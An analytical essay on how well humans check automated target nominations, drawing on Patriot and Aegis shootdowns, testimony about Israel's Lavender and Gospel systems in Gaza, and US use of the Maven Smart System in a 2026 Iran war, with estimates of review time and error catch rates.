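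With one test error per analyst, an experiment would need about 95 analysts in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%. That many specialists may be hard to recruit. *Leading the Convoy*, an earlier comparison of military and civilian reliance on decision aids, recruited 126 undergraduates but only 29 special operations members. Giving each analyst ten test errors would reduce the number of analysts needed, but a sudden run of errors might alert the group with the better software that something had changed.

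Some test errors should be visible in the image and others should come from outdated files, to distinguish careless checking from missing information. Half the analysts could record their own judgment before seeing the nomination, which would show how much the order matters. The researchers would also have to count the correct nominations each group rejected.

Experimenters should also vary the number of nominations per hour, to show whether a faster pace lowers the catch rate. At two minutes a case, the basic version with three groups of 95 analysts would take about 9,500 hours, or roughly five years of one person's working time.

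## Air-defence accidents with automated target classification

Nobody has run that experiment, but armed forces have used software that classifies targets for decades. Air-defence systems label what their radar detects as friendly or hostile, and a crew then approves an attack or stops one. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can often reconstruct what the screens showed and what each person did. Unlike most laboratory studies, these cases involve trained people in real wars. The best documented involve the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile battery, and the US Navy's Aegis, which links radar and missiles on warships.

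### The British Tornado, March 2003

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode the software picks out threats and a person must authorise each launch, so it works as a decision-support system. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon system.

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado GR4A returning from a mission, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado had just begun its descent when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw a missile symbol coming straight at them. They sent a signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a code, but got no reply. They had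 about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The missing reply was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the software already counted it as a sign of a hostile missile. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The aircraft could also have answered with a second code that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded those codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had little idea what else was in the sky. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world and were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land.

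The board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had trained this crew more in recognising generic threats than in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to FlightGlobal, a separate US Central Command report described the operators as newly trained.

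Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) treat the Patriot shootdowns as automation bias in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, noting that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track. Under the stricter definition that Jovchevski and colleagues proposed, the Tornado case probably does not qualify, because the crew had a minute to decide and little on the screen contradicted the label. If it does not, much of the responsibility lies with those who wrote the criteria, designed the training and sent the battery to war without its communications.

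### The American F/A-18, April 2003

On 2 April another Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of how it happened. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot for the Army in the late 1970s and led the Army's research into the shootdowns.

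After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to "ready". Radar interference then produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired without a further command. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18.

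The new safeguard thus let someone approve an attack without knowing it. The officer either had not known that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, and that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

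Unlike Hawley, the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reports that the system had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The board acknowledged that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes. If Hawley is right, a reviewer who studied the F/A-18's own track would have found nothing wrong with it.

### Two false alarms among 41,000 flights

Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, and the board judged it a substantial success. Its batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended and destroyed at least eight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 batteries, so the radars had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

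Patriot crews attacked nine real missiles and two targets mistaken for missiles. Software that mistook only one flight in 20,000 for a missile would produce about two false alarms in 41,000 flights. Real missiles were scarce, like launchers in the city full of trucks, so even such rare mistakes accounted for nearly one attack in five. The crews had trained for heavy missile attacks, in which a missile symbol would usually have been correct.

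Patriot crews' trust in the system developed over time. Hawley recalls that when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews then used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came away very confident in it, although analysts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot hit. Afterwards, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, the general commanding the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A Patriot crew's work closely matches Bainbridge's account of an operator watching an uneventful display.

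### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, which had a shared military and civilian airport, and American intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

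According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's recordings showed that the airliner sent a civilian transponder code and climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it seven minutes later. Two mistaken reports had convinced the crew otherwise.

The first error came from a sailor who saw a military code on a separate device. The device did not follow the selected aircraft automatically, and he had probably left it pointed at the airport, where it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator added that label to the large display the captain used. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The sailor missed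 it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones.

In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats had the same information on his console but did not check it, and passed the descent on as fact. He later said he had trusted the people reporting to him. The captain, busy with the gunboats, had learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire, and he made the final decision in less than a minute.

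Some people doubted the identification. One officer stood up and told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. However, the Sides was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for it.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. His superiors disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending mattered. The head of Central Command thought the last report may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still closing, had not answered any warning and could have attacked from that height.

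### Whether the crew distrusted Aegis

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita present the Vincennes shootdown as a case of bias against automation, and say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The official record supports a weaker claim. The chairman pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify types of aircraft, and that an attacker could also use a civilian code. Aegis held accurate data that made an airliner more likely, but the track was already labelled "unknown, assumed enemy" before anyone mentioned an F-14.

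The adviser never looked at the data, so he seems to have neglected it rather than disbelieved it. The petty officer's case is harder to explain, but the Navy's medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that does not fit that expectation. That would be closer to distrust of the display, although the person need not have any opinion about the machine.

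Another possible explanation is confusion over the system's track numbers. Aegis first called the airliner track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that the Sides had given it. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* says that the captain asked about 4474 after that number had been reassigned to a US Navy jet, which really was descending. This is a weak source, but the investigation's timeline offers some support. It records that an operator briefly selected track 4474 when that number belonged to an aircraft flying at 448 knots, 110 nautical miles away. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, while Aegis had recorded about 380. If the numbering caused the false report, the crew was relying on accurate data about the wrong aircraft, and a clearer display would have helped more than greater trust in the system.

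Excessive trust in software contributed to the Tornado deaths, and failure to use accurate data contributed to the airliner deaths. The formula for wrong approvals counts only the software's mistakes, but people can also misidentify an ambiguous track as a target. A targeting staff that edits nominations or adds its own could make the same mistake.

### Similar automation in the Army and the Navy

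The two systems offer their crews nearly the same choices, as the 2024 comparison sets out.

| What the software does | Aegis setting | Patriot setting |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves identification to a person | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifies tracks itself | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification |
| Picks out threats for a person to attack | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement |
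| Attacks unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy taught their crews to rely on similar automation in different ways. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and an inquiry criticised the training for favouring rote drills over judgment. In the Navy, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may malfunction and tells crews to seek other confirmation. It also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, they must assume the contact is an enemy.

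This makes it plausible that doctrine and training shape how people use a system, independently of its accuracy. If so, an army could change its reviewers' habits without changing its software. But the evidence is thin. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, so it may reflect lessons from that case rather than the habits that led to it. The accidents happened 15 years apart, in different kinds of fighting. The Patriot software was also wrong about the Tornado, whereas Aegis had accurate data about the airliner. A proper comparison would require knowing how Navy crews respond to false alarms and how Army crews respond to correct information they do not expect.

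### What the services changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, responded to the second shootdown by barring the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war, so the lack of further accidents does not show whether the crews had improved. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

The Army added oversight of decisions to fire and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. It taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system is fallible. But he says training did not become substantially longer, and operators still left the job before becoming truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 kept occurring in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the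 script. He gives no numbers, so it is unclear from his account whether they became rarer. The RAF's recommendations after the Tornado dealt more with equipment, such as a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

After the Vincennes shootdown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended redesigning the Aegis displays to set crucial information apart, and considering whether the large screen should show if an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy also set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which developed a decision-support display. Such research can show whether a display helps officers in a simulation, but there appears to be no public figure for how many errors Aegis or Patriot crews caught in service before and after the changes.

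### What accident reports leave uncounted

Accident reports are good evidence of how a check can fail. Investigators compared the Vincennes recordings with what the crew remembered and found that the correct altitude had been available. Investigators can also trace causes that no individual operator would have noticed, such as the missing codes in Kuwait.

Accounts of these accidents cannot show how often a crew's check on the automated classification works. Suppose Patriot crews in 2003 approved two false alarms. Their catch rate would be 0% if they rejected no others, 90% if they rejected 18, and 99% if they rejected 198. The public accounts would look much the same in all three cases, because inquiries are held after shootdowns and not when a crew correctly holds its fire. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, which may include some successful checks, but he does not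 count them. Studying more accidents does not solve this. *Meaning-less Human Control* considers the Patriot and Vincennes cases alongside the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, but those are also failures.

The worst errors in air defence tend to come to light. The crew of the Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14, and their commanders initially passed this on as a confirmed kill, but within hours the commanders learned that an airliner was overdue in Dubai. Mistaken strikes on houses rarely come to light so quickly, so investigators of ground targeting probably hear about a smaller and less representative share of errors.

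## Testimony on the review of AI-nominated targets in Gaza

No public inquiry appears to have examined how Israeli analysts checked the people and buildings that software nominated in Gaza. Most of the evidence is anonymous testimony from soldiers who took part, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute much of it.

### What the Gospel and Lavender produced

The Gospel, Habsora in Hebrew, nominates buildings and other structures that the army believes militants use. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call, reports that these include the private homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until 2023, said that staff had at times found 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machinery produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

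An analyst vets the Gospel's recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a store of coordinates for possible strikes. Dwoskin (2024) describes this process in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. Under the older procedure, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources before a senior officer and a military lawyer validated it.

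Lavender nominates people by scoring almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known members of the two groups. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phones can raise the score. Anyone above a threshold becomes a potential target. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", then tracks the person and alerts an officer when they go home.

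People can influence a Lavender strike by setting the threshold, examining the individual, estimating civilian deaths or refusing final approval. The dispute is mainly about how they examined the individual.

### What six officers said about Lavender

Transcend Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces the investigation of Lavender that +972 and Local Call published on 3 April 2024. The journalists interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets.

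The officers said Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its nominations by hand and found that 90% were correctly linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists wholesale. From then on, the sources said, officers were essentially to treat a nomination as an order, and did not have to ask why Lavender had made it or look at the raw intelligence. Four of the six said Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior.

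B., a senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each of dozens of nominations a day, checking that the target was a man. The army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake, because neither group's military wing has women. Hearing a voice was enough to tell. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". After his check, a strike still needed an assessment of collateral damage.

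Listening for a man's voice could not catch most of the mistakes B. described. He said they usually arose when a suspect had given his phone to a son, an older brother or an unrelated man, so the voice would still be male. Suppose that 100 nominations are wrong and 10 of them lead to a woman. A perfectly attentive reviewer would reject those 10 and approve the other 90, catching 10% of the errors.

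The 90% figure is also less reassuring than it looks. The sample was large enough, since 300 random nominations would put the true share between roughly 87% and 93%. But it measured whether people had links to Hamas at the threshold then in force. B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of an operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. If nobody repeated the sample after such changes, commanders no longer knew the system's precision.

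The sample also does not seem to have covered whether suspects still had their phones. If some phones had changed hands, the resulting errors in locating people would add to the errors in identifying them, and precision would be below 90%.

If a tenth of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly included, that would be about 3,700 people. The true number could be higher, because B. gave 37,000 as the peak, and the total rose when the army lowered the threshold. The 3,700 is not a count of wrong strikes, since the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

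### The army's reply

The IDF told The Guardian, which had early access to the testimony, that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database". It said the database is meant to cross-reference intelligence sources and produce up-to-date information on the operatives of armed groups, and is not "a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The army also said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

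The army also said that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently and verify that they meet the legal definitions. Staff must assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target. The army rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Shoshani, an army spokesman, said that every target also needs approval from an intelligence officer and a field commander (UPI, 2024).

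Much of this is compatible with what the officers said. A database can contain a score for each person, and a list that nobody has formally confirmed can still serve as a strike list if analysts adopt it without looking further. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The conflict is over the independent examination. The directives called for it, but the officers said that in practice the army did not require it for junior suspects.

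The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and people made the final decisions. The tool may not have been Lavender, but he described the same method as the officers did, and he spoke before the dispute began. Three people familiar with the systems also told Dwoskin that Lavender's score estimated how likely a person was to belong to a militant group.

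### Later reporting on the checks

Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Early in the war, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's target centre. Many of the analysts had to vet nominations from the Gospel and Lavender, and vetting took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction. Two people said the army cut this to one when the war began.

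One person said that at certain times analysts only had to confirm that the target was male. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

These accounts may describe different units, periods or kinds of target, so they do not have to conflict.

| Account | Nominations | What people checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
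| B., senior officer | Junior suspects from Lavender | That the target was a man | About 20 seconds |
| Former intelligence officer, quoted by +972 Magazine | Targets from the Gospel | A look before each attack | Not much |
| Dwoskin's sources | Both systems | One corroborating source for Lavender, and at times only the target's sex or nothing | Three minutes to five hours for vetting |
| The army | All targets | Independent examination under its directives | Not stated |

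The later stages of approval may have added little scrutiny. According to the NZ Herald reprint, analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. A former senior official doubted that even the report writers always knew. A commander who cannot tell the two apart may mistake a machine's guess for an analyst's finding.

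Software also shaped the collateral-damage estimate. In a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, one unit used a formula that divided the number of people in a district, estimated from phones connected to a nearby cell tower, by the number who normally lived there. A building with estimated occupancy of 25% or less was marked green and could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier who described this pointed out that the formula missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off. He said calling residents would have been more accurate but much slower.

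Kahn and colleagues discuss Lavender in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets. They judge that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. They cite only Dwoskin for this. She reports checks lasting up to five hours, which counts against the idea that every nomination got a few seconds. But she also reports the male-only check and attacks with no corroboration, so her reporting does not refute B.'s account of his own work.

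The critics' point about confidence levels is stronger. B. himself said that the threshold moved up and down and that commanders authorised the system despite a known error rate of about 10%. The investigation and its critics largely agree on this point.

Other reporting confirms that the systems exist and were widely used, but not how long people spent checking the targets. Sophia Goodfriend writes in *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, that her own sources confirmed that Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy were widely used. In 2026 Haaretz described internal army documents on software aboard Israeli drones that detects and classifies targets from live video. The documents suggest that automatic nomination has spread beyond Lavender and the Gospel, but they do not measure human review.

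### Whether analysts drifted or commanders ordered a brief check

Public debate about Lavender often confuses two explanations for such short checks. One is that analysts were supposed to examine each person but gradually stopped as the machine kept turning out to be right. The other is that commanders decided junior suspects deserved only a brief check, and analysts followed orders. Only the first is Bainbridge's irony, because an analyst ordered to listen for a man's voice was never asked to monitor the machine and so has not become worse at it.

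Most of the testimony suggests that orders shaped how officers reviewed targets. The army approved wholesale use of the AI nominations after a test. One source said that officers treated mistakes "statistically", and another that it was not worth an officer's time to verify a junior militant. Two people described the move from two corroborating sources to one as a change in the rules.

Pressure for more targets also encouraged brief checks. B. said superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets. A source in the army's target division said staff felt they were judged on how many targets they generated. The number of nominations alone cannot explain why B. spent so little time on each, since 60 nominations at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes, although other duties may have filled his day.

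B. also described something closer to drift. At first, he said, staff checked the machine's output for mistakes, but "at some point we relied on the automatic system". Checking only that the target was male became the protocol after they found that Lavender was right most of the time. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Analysts may have drifted into looking less closely before the army made this official. The troops who skipped corroboration may also have drifted, but the soldier who described them mentioned poor training.

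Commanders can also trust a machine too much, but accepting a measured error rate is a different failing. A commander who knows that about one nomination in ten is wrong and approves the nominations anyway has decided to tolerate the mistakes. Two of the six officers said that the army also permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. A more attentive analyst could not have changed either decision.

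Dwoskin's reporting offers better evidence for another part of Bainbridge's argument, the loss of knowledge. Unit 8200 reorganised around engineers and cut Arabic specialists, and by October 2023 engineering and technical staff made up 60% of the unit. An internal audit found that some of its Arabic-language software misunderstood slang. Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not tell when they were talking about fruit. A unit with fewer Arabic speakers has fewer people who would notice such an error.

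Two former commanders believe that the emphasis on technology also weakened a culture in which junior analysts could warn senior officers directly. They cite an analyst who had found Hamas's plans for crossing the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. The unit had removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, so some of the criticism may come from people who lost an internal argument. Even if they are right, this loss of expertise came largely from staffing decisions, not only from analysts getting out of practice.

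### What the testimony can establish

Anonymity is not a good reason to dismiss these accounts. Dwoskin notes that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, so serving soldiers can hardly speak under their own names. Several people described the male-only check to two sets of journalists, although the two groups of sources may overlap. B. called his own role a stamp of approval even though he defended Lavender, so he had little reason to invent a story that makes its safeguard look ineffective.

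For at least part of the war, some units therefore probably approved strikes on junior suspects after checking little more than their sex. The testimony cannot show how many strikes were approved this way or how long the average check took, because the six officers saw only part of a large operation and people who talk to critical journalists are not a random sample of analysts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests speed mattered more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems.

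The army's records could settle most of this. The text and date of the authorisation would show what the army asked analysts to do, and when. Logs of when each analyst opened a nomination, what they read and when they decided would show whether checks became shorter before the order or only after it. A gradual fall in checking time before the order, at different speeds for different analysts, would be evidence of drift, while a sudden fall across the whole unit in late October 2023 would point to an order.

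To measure the catch rate, investigators would have to compare the identities of the people killed with those of the intended targets, and also examine the nominations that analysts rejected. Some records of those rejections may not exist. An after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the army had discarded intelligence that analysts had examined and judged not to be a target, so the Gospel had examples of targets but none of non-targets.

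## Target volume and review time in US operations with Maven

The testimony from Gaza describes how particular officers reviewed nominations but gives few totals. For American operations, commanders, contractors and journalists have published large target numbers but almost nothing about how long anyone spent reviewing each target. Most of the numbers come from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

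### From a detection to a strike order

American forces used the Maven Smart System in that war. The data company Palantir builds it for the Pentagon, and Project Maven's computer-vision models feed into it. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the CSIS explainer.

A strike can begin when a model finds a vehicle in a satellite image. The program draws a yellow box around the vehicle, and a user confirms or corrects the model's label. The vehicle also appears as a dot on a shared map, with its coordinates and whether it is friendly or hostile. If the user selects it as a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The program then sends the request up the chain of command, according to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how the US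 Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. After approval, the user orders the strike and watches its effect on the same screen.

Much of the speed comes from moving information faster. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to run through eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said staff spent about 3% of their time analysing data and 97% collecting it before such technology was available.

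In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, to classified networks. Staff can ask such a model questions in plain English and get a summary of the situation with possible courses of action. A former technology chief of Maven at the NGA told Manson that the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. According to a Guardian report relayed in The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*, Palantir's software can use automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. A lawyer who starts from such an evaluation reviews the file less independently than one who starts from the evidence.

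The model behind these tools may change. After a dispute over contract terms in 2026, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. Newsmax names Google, xAI and OpenAI as possible replacements. Reviewers' experience with one model's mistakes may be a poor guide to the next model's.

### What the published figures count

The published figures measure different things, and one comes from a company with a product to sell.

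| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matching a cell of more than 2,000 | Staff in a targeting cell, in exercises | Probasco |
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target, as a goal | Army leaders, according to Probasco |
| 2,000 in two weeks by one person | Targets planned, apparently | Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer (vendor claim) |
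| 1,000 a day, later 5,000 | Targets the system can process | Manson |
| More than 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck in Iran | US Central Command |
| 300 to 500 a day after three weeks | Targets struck in Iran | CSIS |
| More than 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck in Iran | US Central Command |

No row gives the number of nominations or approvals, so readers can't work out an approval rate. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day. American forces struck about 1,000 targets that day, so if that figure is right, commanders approved nearly every option. NDTV more likely confused the two numbers.

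Sources disagree on the number of strikes. NDTV reports 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, while The Jerusalem Post reports that Central Command's updates gave 900 targets after 24 hours, 1,200 after 48 and 1,700 after 72. The monitoring group Airwars also estimated 1,000 targets a day, but for American and Israeli forces together, and partly by assuming that Israel kept up its first-day rate.

The later totals agree better. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, which is within the range in CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. American forces reached 2,000 targets in Iran in four days. For comparison, the coalition against Islamic State took about six months to carry out 2,000 strikes in Iraq and Syria, according to Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, cited by the Greek news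 site Newsbeast.

Software explains only part of this. Manson told Hendrix that the first day's total of 1,000 strikes "doesn't have to be because of AI". An attacker who chooses when to start a war can prepare its opening targets for months, so 1,000 strikes in a day do not mean that staff reviewed 1,000 nominations that day. Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes the slower pace that followed to aircraft maintenance, crew rest and the time needed to develop targets, of which only the last relates to review.

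GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives Manson's figures of 1,000 and 5,000 for the targets the system could "process" in a day before and after it gained language models. Processing a target might mean displaying a detection, completing a file or obtaining an approval, and a reviewer's work would be quite different in each case. The increase matches the fivefold gain in speed that an anonymous NGA official described in Manson's book, so the two are probably the same claim. At 5,000 a day, the system could have processed 190,000 targets in the 38 days when American forces struck 13,000. Either Central Command used little of that capacity, or software and staff discarded more than nine in ten of the targets before a strike.

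In its exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, using about 20 people where that cell had more than 2,000. Units in these exercises practise the whole process but fire at practice targets. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a small staff can keep up the pace, but little evidence of how many of its targets would be wrong in a war.

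Sankar made a much larger claim in a Bloomberg interview that Democracy Now! broadcast. He said that in the Iraq war 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. That would mean each person became more than 1,000 times as productive. Even if he is right about the planning, one person working 12 hours a day would have had about five minutes for each target.

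### Minutes per nomination

Nobody appears to have published how many people review nominations in Maven. Manson counts more than 25,000 accounts and CSIS extrapolates to roughly 80,000 users, but most of them presumably do other work. Any estimate of review time therefore has to assume a number of reviewers.

Suppose ten reviewers each work a 12-hour shift every day and do nothing but review. Together they have 7,200 minutes a day. The table also shows how many reviewers it would take to give every nomination half an hour.

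| Nominations a day | Time for each with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 24 minutes | 13 |
| 500 | 14.4 minutes | 21 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 minutes | 42 |
| 5,000 | 86 seconds | 208 |

These times are upper limits, because reviewers also eat, hand over to colleagues and wait for files to open. If two people have to review each nomination, the time for each review halves. In 86 seconds, a reviewer can compare an image with its label but can't request a new image, find a second source or call an analyst who knows the street, so errors from outdated files are likely to get through.

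The right-hand column shows that review time is partly a choice. Giving half an hour to each of 5,000 nominations would take 208 analysts, about a tenth of the Iraq war cell's staff. Analysts with the right training and security clearance are scarce, and a commander may have better uses for them. But an army that reports a hundredfold reduction in staff can hardly argue that it has too few people for longer reviews.

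### Why saved time becomes more targets

If each target takes less work, an army can review each one for longer, attack more of them or employ fewer people. The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is an example of employing fewer people. Several pressures favour attacking more targets over reviewing each one for longer.

According to Probasco, General Michael Kurilla, who led the 18th Airborne Corps and later Central Command, judged Maven's developers by the efficiency of targeting instead of by software milestones. This was sensible, since a program can meet every milestone and still be useless to soldiers. But a team judged by efficiency has reason to remove whatever slows targeting, including careful review.

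Officials also want faster decisions. Deputy defense secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a March 2026 memo that AI-enabled decision-making should be "the cornerstone" of the Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces, and made Maven a permanent programme. Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, and the NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, has described the same aim. If a cell of 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Rejected targets count towards the goal as well as chosen ones, but long reviews make it harder to meet.

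Some targets, such as mobile launchers, can move before they are struck. The missile specialist Fabian Hoffmann thinks that image recognition may help explain American success against Iranian launchers, Newsbeast reports. In such cases a slow check can lead to deaths. Delay does much less harm when the target is a building, which cannot move. One example is the school in Minab that, according to press reports, American forces hit on the first day. But if one staff handles both kinds of target from one queue, it may start to review buildings at the pace that launchers require.

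Finally, strikes are easy to count. Central Command reported its progress as a running total of targets hit. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war had surprised them. There is no matching total for correct rejections, so a reviewer who takes a family's house off the list gives a commander nothing to announce, and the extra review time shows up as delay.

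The pressure could grow as obvious targets run out. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, had told the Pentagon that its list of targets in Iran was largely exhausted, according to an Axios report relayed by the Palestinian news agency Wattan. There is no public evidence that Central Command then accepted weaker nominations, as B. said the Israeli army did with Lavender. The exhausted list may equally be a sign that it refused to.

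### A targeter who clicked "accept"

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it. According to GZERO Media, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little insight into why the machine had flagged them. This looks more like Bainbridge's irony than most of the testimony about Lavender, because the Israeli officers described orders to check briefly, whereas the American seems to have gradually begun doing so as his trust grew.

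This is one person's experience, reported secondhand. His clicks may have confirmed labels on objects that other people would examine again, or sent target nominations straight to a commander. His repeated acceptances do not prove that he checked poorly, but his lack of insight into why the machine produced its output is harder to excuse.

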